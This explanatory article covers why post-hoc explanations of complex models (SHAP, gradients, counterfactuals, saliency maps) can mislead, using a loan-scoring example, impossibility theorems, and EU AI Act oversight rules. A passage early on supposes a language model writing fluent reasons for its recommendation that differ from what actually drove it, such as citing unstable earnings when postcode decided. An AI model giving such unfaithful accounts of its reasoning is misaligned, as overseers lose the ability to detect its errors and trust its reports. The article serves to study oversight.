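# Why complex machine learning models are hard to explain, and why people stop checking outputs that come with explanations

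## What an explanation is supposed to do for the person who reads it

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system produced a particular output. People want such accounts mostly for machine learning models, which are programs whose rules come from fitting them to past data. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list loans, graduate admissions and job interviews among the decisions that now depend on automated systems. The fitted rules are often far too large for anyone to read, so researchers have developed methods that generate explanations. The European Union has also written a right to explanation into law. Both the methods and the law rest on the expectation that people who can see the reasons for an output are better able to notice when it is wrong.

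Suppose a bank feeds two facts about each applicant, income and existing debt, into a model that returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The bank's rule is to refuse anyone who scores above 65. One applicant, with a low income and almost no debt, scores 70. A loan officer sees the score, the recommended refusal and a short list of reasons, and has a few minutes to accept the refusal or override it.

The panel's possible contents depend on the model. If the model is a table that assigns points to each income band and each level of debt, the officer can add up the score by hand. A model that simple needs no separate explanation. The officer can't work through several hundred decision trees or a neural network in the same way. For these models, the bank can run a second program that uses the model and one applicant's data to explain the output afterwards, without changing the model. This is called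 a post-hoc explanation. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the score, or a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a counterfactual explanation might state that with €4,000 of debt, this applicant would have scored 58 and got the loan.

A bank that uses a language model to assess the whole file can also have the model write out reasons for its own recommendation. The model may write this self-explanation before or after its answer. Step-by-step text that it writes before the final answer is called chain of thought. In both cases the explanation comes from the same system that the bank is trying to check, and the reasons it gives, however fluent, may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

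Post-hoc methods are attractive largely because they work on any model, so a bank can get an explanation without giving up accuracy. But according to Günther and colleagues, Rudin called in 2019 for people to stop using these methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

### How SHAP divides up a score

The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 and which uses arithmetic from game theory. It starts from the model's average score and measures how the expected score changes as each of the applicant's features becomes known. Suppose the average risk score over all applicants is 50. Given only this applicant's low income, the expected score is 60. Given only the applicant's small debt, it is 40, because people with little debt are generally good risks. Given both, it is 70. Perhaps low earners without debts have no record of repaying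 anything, and the model has learned that pattern.

SHAP divides up the 20-point difference between 50 and 70 among the features. Income's share depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages that share over every possible order.

| Order in which the features become known | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +10 (50 to 60) | +10 (60 to 70) |
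| Debt, then income | +30 (40 to 70) | −10 (50 to 40) |
| Average | +20 | 0 |

Income gets 20 and debt gets 0, which add up to the 20 points. The calculation is the same with more features. If v(S) is the expected score when only the features in a set S are known, the contribution of feature j is the weighted sum of v(S with j added) − v(S) over every set S that leaves j out. With n features, the weight for each set is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

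Günther and colleagues describe two common ways to compute v(S). The observational version averages over the values the unknown features take among people who share the known ones, so the 60 would be an average over debts typical of low earners. The interventional version averages over debts in the whole population, regardless of income. The two versions can give different attributions for the same model and applicant.

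Debt gets a SHAP value of 0 because it raised the score by 10 in one order and lowered it by 10 in the other. But debt also decided the case. If the expected score given the income alone is 60, then at least some debt figures would have brought this applicant to 60 or below, and the bank would have lent. An officer who takes 0 to mean that debt was irrelevant, and so rechecks only the income, will miss a typing error in the debt field. The 0 is correct as an average over orders, but the officer wanted to know which facts the refusal depended on, and the counterfactual about €4,000 of debt comes closer to showing that. In a model that simply adds a term for income to a term for debt, which the officer could have read directly, the interventional version of SHAP rules out such cancelling because each feature contributes the same amount in either order. The observational version does not rule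 it out if income and debt are correlated, since learning one also changes what to expect of the other.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. The counterfactual in the loan case is faithful but implausible, because few loan officers expect more debt to help an applicant. A language model that recommended refusal because of the applicant's postcode might write that the reason was unstable earnings, which would be plausible but false. The officer can judge plausibility at a glance, but judging faithfulness requires access to the model and a way to test it, which loan officers rarely have.

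Faithfulness and plausibility can even conflict. When a model has gone wrong, a faithful account of its reasons ought to look odd, and that oddness alerts the reader. A method that always produces sensible-looking reasons would remove this warning sign.

Faithfulness is also not enough by itself. The explanation "the score depended on the information in the application" is completely faithful but useless. Günther and colleagues raise this objection to faithfulness as a standard, and also ask whether the reader learns anything new about the model from an explanation.

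### The argument for explanations has two links

The case for showing reasons to the loan officer depends on the explanation carrying information about the model and on the officer using that information to catch errors.

Günther and colleagues make the claim about information precise. Before seeing any reasons, the officer knows only that the model gives this applicant a 70, and many possible models would give the same score. An explanation rules some of them out. They call it informative if the remaining models form a less complex collection than before. They prove that several popular methods, including SHAP, don't meet this definition on complex models unless the reader also knows something about how simple or stable the model is.

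*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of ambition for human oversight. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next level, error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Success there depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. At the most demanding level, called synergy, the person and the system together outperform either alone. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

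A loan officer who reads a panel of reasons is at least trying to detect errors. The reasons can help only if the officer has something to compare them with, such as a payslip in the file, and has the time and authority to act on a discrepancy. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

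Either claim can fail while the other holds. The officer might ignore an informative explanation or carefully study a fictitious one. The argument for explanations is different for other readers, such as developers. A developer looking through thousands of attributions may find that the model relies on a corrupted data field, even if no single attribution would have alerted a loan officer. Gaube and colleagues classify this work as systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs.

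Three terms that are often confused in ordinary usage describe how the officer's part can go wrong. Overreliance is accepting an automated output that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself, as when the officer reads the score and never opens the payslip. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right, as when an officer who opened every payslip in January opens one in ten by June. Overreliance can happen without either tendency, because a diligent officer may check the file and still miss the error. Complacency does no harm on days when the system is right. A study that counts accepted errors therefore measures overreliance, but identifying the cause requires further evidence, such as a record of what people looked at.

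### When checking is worth the trouble

It would be a mistake to treat every unchecked output as a lapse. Checking takes time, and a simple rule shows when the time is well spent. Let a be the system's accuracy, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − a) × L. With a check, it is (1 − a) × (1 − d) × L, plus c. Checking pays when

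(1 − a) × d × L > c.

Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time, a check catches half of its errors (d = 0.5), an error costs €2,000 (L) and a check costs €20 of the officer's time (c). The expected saving from a check is 0.05 × 0.5 × €2,000, or €50, so the officer should check. At 99 per cent accuracy the expected saving falls to €10, and checking every file becomes a waste. The break-even accuracy is 1 − c/(dL), here 98 per cent.

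The rule leaves out the cost of checks that lead the officer to overturn a correct decision. This cost rises with the model's accuracy, because there are more correct decisions to overturn. If the officer overturns 2 per cent of the decisions that the model got right, and each such reversal also costs €2,000, then at 95 per cent accuracy the reversals cost 0.95 × 0.02 × 2,000, or €38 per file. That reduces the benefit of a check from €50 to €12, which is less than the €20 that the check costs.

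An explanation can change both d and c. It can raise d by showing that the score is based on an income of €18,000 when the payslip lists €81,000. It can also lower d, as the zero for debt would if the error were in the debt field. A panel that directs the officer to the right document might reduce c, the cost of a check, from €20 to €8, which would make checking worthwhile even at 99 per cent accuracy. However, the panel also takes time to read.

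The remaining effect is on how accurate the officer believes the system is, which may differ from its true accuracy, a. People act on this belief, and a fluent set of reasons may raise it even if the system has not changed. If the true accuracy is 95 per cent but the panel reassures the officer that it is 99, the officer will skip a check that was worth €30 net on every file. An explanation would help if it lowered confidence in the wrong outputs and raised it in the right ones, so that the officer spent the minutes where the errors are. An explanation that raises confidence in every output only reduces checking. Experiments on users are needed to find out which of these effects dominates.

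Checking takes the officer c minutes, while much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. An officer who sensibly limits checks based on the consequences for officers may still check far too little from the applicant's point of view.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns parts of this reasoning into legal duties. Its heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many of these by use. The National Law Review lists credit assessment as one of those uses, so the loan model is a fair example. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. In this case the deployer is the bank.

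*Article 13* in the European Commission's edition requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that state, among other things, the expected level of accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. In the checking rule, this is information about *a*. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for specific groups of people, which matters because a single average can hide a group for whom checking is worthwhile. The instructions must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The article does not oblige every provider to supply feature attributions or any other particular kind of explanation.

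*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight. The provider must deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Awareness is a modest aim, since an officer who knows about automation bias may still have too little time to check each output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

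*Article 86* in the European Commission's edition is for a different reader, the applicant. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of nearly all the high-risk systems in Annex III, but applies only where other Union law does not already provide it. Because the wording covers the bank's whole procedure, an account of the model's arithmetic alone would probably not satisfy it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision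 effectively. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods could be appropriate under the Act without further information about the model.

Most of this does not yet apply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the high-risk requirements, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product safety laws.

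It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It sits outside the postponed chapter, so the *Article 86* page of the unofficial edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its date as 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. One could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to Annex III directly. The transitional rules weigh against this reading, because for a high-risk system already in use before the new dates, the Act binds its operators only if the design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private bank that keeps its present credit model unchanged could therefore remain outside these duties well after December 2027.

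## What mathematics proves about explaining complex models

An explanation can help the loan officer only if it contains information about the model. Several groups of researchers have defined that condition precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and most of the theorems are negative. A proof covers every model in a class, which no experiment can do. But an impossibility proof usually shows only that an explanation can mislead, not how often this happens with the models that banks and hospitals train. How well the proof applies to those models depends on its assumptions.

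### Attributions that leave the officer guessing

Suppose the officer wants to know whether the applicant's score would rise or fall if the debt were slightly larger. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of attribution methods, the officer can't determine this from the attribution for debt if the model is flexible enough.

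The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs such as the training data. For the loan applicant, SHAP's attributions of 20 and 0 add up to the difference between the output of 70 and the average of 50. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would produce alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

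Bilodeau and colleagues treat the officer's question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with debt near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The officer may apply any rule to the attribution, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the score rises, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. An officer who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30 per cent of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. These add up to 1, as they would for any other rate of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that when the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule has a total above 1.

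The proof builds two models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. If a model uses only debt, completeness requires the attribution for debt to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. (If the model has other features but ignores them, linearity reduces the problem to this case.) Suppose the applicant owes €1,000 and scores 70. Between €500 and €1,500 of debt, the score rises by one point for every extra €100 in model A and falls by one point in model B. Outside that range, each curve can take any shape that makes the average score 50, so debt gets an attribution of 20 in both models. The bank lends at scores of 65 or below, so the applicant should pay off €500 under model A but borrow €500 more under model B. A rule that uses only the attribution of 20 must treat the two models alike, so the more often it gives the right advice for one, the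 more often it gives the wrong advice for the other. Changing the distant parts of the curves can also give both models an attribution of 0 or −20 without affecting their behaviour near the applicant.

This construction needs a baseline that includes inputs outside the range the officer is asking about, as baselines nearly always do. It also needs a class of models that can combine any local behaviour with straight-line segments elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, qualify because they compute piecewise linear functions. Linear models lack this flexibility, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

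The theorem undermines two common ways of reading attributions. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant, as in the debt example. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which interpreted values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That conclusion may have been right, but the values alone could not support it.

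A rule's worst case may be a contrived model that training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study average behaviour in a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where n is a fixed power of at least 2 and a is a random number from the standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the actual slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, but too unreliable for a loan officer to depend on. In their tests on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to chance in most cases.

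### Running the model instead

The officer in this theorem sees only the attribution, but anyone who can run the model has a better option. The bank's software could recompute the applicant's score for every debt from €0 to €10,000 in steps of €100, which takes 101 runs, and show the officer which amounts would have led to a loan. The officer would then see that the refusal depends on the debt field.

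Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for one task of this kind, finding out whether the model responds to a feature at all. The method is to try n random values of the feature within a distance δ of the actual one, and to conclude that the feature matters if the output ever changes. A model that ignores the feature never changes its output, so there are no false alarms. To limit the misses, they assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz.) If the output does change by ε or more somewhere in the range, the method detects this with probability

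1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40 per cent chance of success. Five runs then detect the dependence with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features a question considers in combination, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that in the worst case no method can do much better. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears on an X-ray, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. One would expect a figure of that size if the chance of success per run fell from 0.4 to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 9,500. Direct querying therefore suits a narrow question about a few fields but is impractical for an open-ended question about a photograph, so whoever designs the officer's panel has to decide first which question it should answer.

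### Two models that look identical from one point

The gradient, which is the model's rate of change with respect to each feature, does better than SHAP on questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that within a small enough neighbourhood a rule based on the gradient can tell perfectly whether the model is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still do no better than guessing there, because their values also depend on the distant baseline. The difficulty is that "small enough" depends on the model. Compare two functions of a single feature:

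f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 1 − cos(100πx).

At x = 0, f and g both equal 0 and have a slope of 1, since the slope of g is 1 + 100π sin(100πx) and sin 0 = 0. A person who learns only the output and gradient at x = 0 therefore can't tell them apart. But at x = 0.01 the cosine in g is −1, so f gives 0.01 and g gives 2.01. If x stood for debt in units of €10,000, the two values of x would be only €100 apart.

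This kind of ambiguity is what Günther and colleagues capture when they call an explanation informative only if it makes the set of models still possible less complex. They measure complexity by the set's ability to fit noise. Take n data points and give each one a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. From the set, pick the function whose outputs match these labels best, and record the average product of output and label. The mean of this best match, over many tosses and many draws of data points, is the Rademacher complexity:

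Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where F is the set of functions and σᵢ is the random label of the point xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels at all has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function in it has a complexity of 0, because one fixed function matches random labels only by luck. An explanation has to lower this number to count as informative, so merely ruling out a few functions is not enough.

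Gradient explanations fail this test on the set of all differentiable functions. One can bend the function that fits the random labels best, within a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant, until its slope there agrees with the explanation, without changing the output at any other data point. The functions that agree with the explanation can therefore fit noise just as well as the full set. The same argument works for functions that stay within a fixed distance of a straight line but can vary freely inside that band, such as f and g, which are never more than 1 away from the line x + 1.

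A limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope can change, restores the information. Suppose the reader knows that the curvature never exceeds 2. Any function with value 0 and slope 1 at x = 0 must then lie within ½ × 2 × 0.01² = 0.0001 of 0.01 at x = 0.01. That rules out g, whose curvature at 0 is (100π)², or almost 98,700. A limit of 100,000 would not rule it out. Günther and colleagues first tried limiting only the steepness of the function but found that this was not enough.

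### Which guarantees make an explanation informative

SHAP is a harder case because it averages the model's output over large parts of the input space. But under the interventional version, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average output and on outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of exactly €18,000. If incomes and debts vary continuously, no two people share an exact figure. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore enclose each of a sample of other applicants in a tiny box that avoids the first applicant's exact values, and give each box any label, while the rest of the tree keeps the first applicant's SHAP values unchanged. So those SHAP values don't restrict the model's outputs for anyone else in the sample.

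Günther and colleagues obtain the same result for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is surprising because interventional SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. The officer would know exactly how much a debt of €1,000 contributed to the score, but could infer nothing from that about how much a debt of €1,001 would contribute.

They also cover anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below €20,000 and debt below €2,000", together with how often inputs that satisfy the rule get the same decision. The table gives their main results.

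| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; straight lines with small wiggles | Functions with limited steepness and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
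| Anchor without exceptions | | Even trees of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different decision | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the score at the counterfactual is known |
| Counterfactual: provably the nearest such input | | Even trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions |

Anchors without exceptions and provably nearest counterfactuals succeed because they guarantee something about a whole region. If the nearest applicant with a different decision is €3,000 of debt away, everyone closer gets the same decision. Practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest, so its explanations are weaker and guarantee nothing about the region.

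A developer can also add a guarantee to the explanation without changing the model. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast explanations change within that radius. Gradient explanations with this guarantee are informative even for functions with limited steepness and unlimited curvature, for which a gradient alone is uninformative. But someone has to establish that the guarantee is true, and the officer can't do that from the panel.

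The proof for SHAP assumes continuous data, whereas many real applicants share a rounded income or a job category. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for large enough samples if the data lie on a known grid of values, which is closer to the real case. Real models also have a finite size. A bank's model might add up 500 trees of depth 6, which one could rewrite as a single tree with a depth of at most 3,000, so the positive result for limited depth applies. But the proof of that result uses samples of at least 2ᴷ data points for trees of depth K, and 2³⁰⁰⁰ is a number with 904 digits. Even an informative explanation may tell people far too little to be useful, because the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however slight. Günther and colleagues say the next problem to solve is how to measure the amount of information an explanation carries.

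An explanation can be useful even if it is not "informative". The counterfactual that this applicant would have scored 58 with €4,000 of debt is a true fact about one other input, and a single such fact does not lower the complexity of a large set of functions. But an officer who finds a loan statement for €4,000 in the file has exactly the answer the case requires. The theorems are a much bigger problem for a reader who wants to generalise, for example from one applicant's gradient to the treatment of similar applicants.

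### When good advice has to jump

Stability helps a reader who wants to learn about the model, but it can conflict with giving people useful advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) study recourse, the changes people could make to get a better decision. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards such a change for everyone who has one within reach. It is robust if its attributions change continuously, so that a tiny difference between two people never produces a jump in the advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for a very broad range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

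One of their examples is a website that checks the contrast of profile photos. Let d be the face's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the website accepts a photo if d² is at least 1, and the user can change d by at most 1. If d is slightly positive, say 0.1, the user can reach 1 by lightening the face but can't reach −1 by darkening it, so the attribution must be positive, meaning lighten. If d is slightly negative, say −0.1, it must be negative, meaning darken. An attribution that changes continuously must therefore be zero at d = 0, which indicates neither direction, even though the user could succeed by going either way.

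The result of Fokkema and colleagues covers every attribution method, as well as counterfactual explanations if they are read as lists of changes to the input. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues excludes counterfactuals because they are not complete, but it applies at every input, while the conflict over recourse arises only where the right direction switches. Fokkema and colleagues suggest showing people more than one option, or using models for which the conflict cannot occur, such as linear ones. Opposite advice for two nearly identical applicants does not necessarily mean that the model or the explanation is faulty, since correct advice sometimes has to differ between them.

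### How long a complete explanation must be

These results all concern explanations that give little information about the model. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) study explanations that describe the model completely, and conclude that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

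Each condition needs a mathematical definition. The measure of performance is Q(y|x), the probability that the AI assigns to the correct output y for an input x. The log perplexity, −log Q(y|x), measures in bits how unexpected the correct output is under the model, and it is low for a good model. The measure of complexity is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, but a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute, to any precision, the probability that the AI assigns to every possible output.

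Interpretability is the hardest condition to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with a necessary condition, that the explanation be short. The full list of a model's parameters, for instance, is completely faithful but too long for anyone to read. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion parameters of 8 bits each has 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read.

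If ℓ(x) is the length in bits of the explanation for input x, and E stands for the average over the environment, the theorem is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2 log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI or the input. Apart from the logarithm and the constant, log perplexity plus explanation length is at least as large as the complexity of the outputs.

The proof uses the explanation to compress data. With a completely faithful explanation, someone can reconstruct the AI's probabilities, Q(y|x). A standard coding method can then encode the correct output in about −log Q(y|x) bits, because likely outputs get short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program that prints the output, and by definition no such program is shorter than C(y|x). So if the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation must be long.

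How long an explanation must be depends on the outputs, and the theorem is weak for individual decisions. A program can print any output by containing it, so an output's complexity can hardly exceed its length. A credit score between 0 and 100 takes less than 7 bits, and the constant c, which absorbs the length of several fixed programs, is easily larger than that. A 500-word answer from a language model has about 2,800 characters of 7 bits each, so its complexity is at most about 19,600 bits. The minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation is then at most about 2,800 characters, the length of the answer itself, which people can read without trouble.

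If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the statement that the output for this applicant is 70 is a completely faithful explanation. It satisfies the definition used by Suzuki and Wang because it fixes the probability of every possible score, but the officer learns nothing new from it.

Even for long outputs, part of the complexity may be randomness. No model's average log perplexity can be lower than the entropy of the environment, which is the average surprise under the true probabilities. The left side of the inequality is already large to that extent, so the explanation can stay short. Suzuki and Wang point out that if complexity were replaced with entropy, the inequality would imply nothing about the length of explanations. To show that complexity can be much larger than entropy, they use an environment that always returns the same long, random string. A complete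 explanation must contain that string, but it is not hard to understand, because it only has to say that the system always prints it.

The coding argument is stronger when one explanation must cover the whole model. Suppose a model can recall a million unrelated ten-digit telephone numbers. Each number takes about 33 bits, and one can treat the million questions as one long input with one long output. A complete explanation of the model must then contain about 33 million bits, or 4.7 million characters. In general, a complete explanation must contain every arbitrary fact the model has learned. This supports the conclusion that nobody will read a complete account of a large language model. It doesn't rule out explaining how the model handles a particular request. In the telephone example, a reader would learn most of what matters from the words "it looks up stored numbers".

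### Partial explanations and readable models

Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend partial explanations. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, and regulators to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful to the model. Few loan officers would ask for more, because they want to know whether a particular refusal was based on a mistake rather than how the model treats every possible applicant.

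That modest aim avoids the bound on length, but it only partly avoids the other theorems. Even a remark about one decision, such as "The score depended heavily on debt", means that the score would have been different with other debts, which is a claim about how the model behaves at other inputs. Günther and colleagues give a similar answer to critics who think that an explanation need only account for one decision. They note that all practical methods compute their explanations by probing the model at other inputs, so the explanation and the model's behaviour at those inputs constrain each other. A partial explanation is much more reliable when it reports what the model did on actual runs, as a counterfactual or a sweep through possible debts does, than when it compresses the model's behaviour into one number per feature and leaves the reader to infer the behaviour from those numbers.

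In 2019, Rudin proposed avoiding the problem by using models that people can read from the start, such as a points table or a shallow tree. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two can't differ. According to Fokkema and colleagues, Rudin also faults post-hoc explanations for often giving too little detail. The theorems lend some support to the argument for readable models. Attributions are reliable for linear models and SHAP is informative for shallow trees, but an officer could read those models without help.

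The support is incomplete, because some models are too large to read but still smooth enough for explanations to be informative. Günther and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 that built image classifiers with high accuracy and low curvature. Nobody could read these networks like a points table, but their gradients give some information about how they behave near a given input.

The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models are less accurate. How much less depends on the data. For the kind of tables a bank uses, the loss may be small. Bilodeau and colleagues found gradients more useful for networks trained on tables than for those trained on images, and they suspect that the networks had learned fairly simple functions from the tables. If that is right, a simple model could have learned much the same thing. For language, the evidence suggests a larger loss. Suzuki and Wang note that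 text generation did not perform well enough until large language models arrived, and they expect no short program to match these models. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and argues that a complete set of readable rules would be an expert system, a type of program that proved weaker. But people wrote the rules for those systems by hand, and their failure does not show that every possible set of rules would fail.

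A small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if it makes errors easier to catch. In the earlier example, each error loses €2,000, and a check costs €20 and catches half of the errors. If officers check every file and the model is 95 per cent accurate, the expected cost per file is 0.05 × 0.5 × €2,000 + €20, or €70. A readable model that is 94 per cent accurate makes more errors, but it costs no more overall if officers catch about 58 per cent of them. This calculation leaves out correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn. A bank can measure the difference in accuracy by fitting both models to the same data and comparing them on new applicants. It would have to test its officers to find out whether the readable model would raise the share of errors they catch from 50 to 58 per cent.

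## Tests of whether explanations match what the model did

Tests on trained models can show how often explanations mislead in practice. Nobody has the true explanation of a complex model's output to compare with the one on the officer's panel, so researchers change something they control, in the model or its input, and check whether the explanation changes as it should. Suppose the bank swapped its credit model for one that assigns scores at random. If the panel still listed the same reasons, those reasons could not have come from the model. Or suppose someone added a remark to an applicant's file and the recommendation flipped. Written reasons that didn't mention the remark would leave out what changed the recommendation.

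Failing such a test is strong evidence against an explanation, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because the explanation may respond to the one change the researchers tried and miss others.

### Scrambling the network's weights

The best-known test of this kind concerns saliency maps. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, in which the brightest pixels are supposed to have contributed most to the model's output. Researchers had often judged these maps by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that reflects its learning should look very different.

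The plain gradient map changed when layers of the network were randomised, and so did Grad-CAM, which applies the gradient to the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values as it passes back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random. In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess at new ones. The gradient maps again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

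Guided backpropagation produces maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any classifier. This similarity helps to explain why people had not noticed that the maps don't faithfully show what the model did. An outlined bird seems a good reason for the label "bird", and it would seem just as good if the network's weights were random.

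Integrated Gradients had a mixed result, because whether it passes depends on whether one keeps the signs of the attributions. If one ranks the pixels by the size of their attributions and ignores the signs, the ranking stays similar after several blocks of layers have become random. With the signs included, the correlation falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. The bird was also still visible on the maps after several blocks were random. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

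*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these checks depend on the task. The experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and it passed the check because its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified two reasons why the test ranks methods badly. First, the similarity score contains the covariance between the maps before and after scrambling, so two unrelated maps of pure noise get a nearly perfect result. A noisy method therefore looks more sensitive to the weights than it is. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above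 them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after scrambling.

In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of an image that a map ranked highest and recorded how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test.

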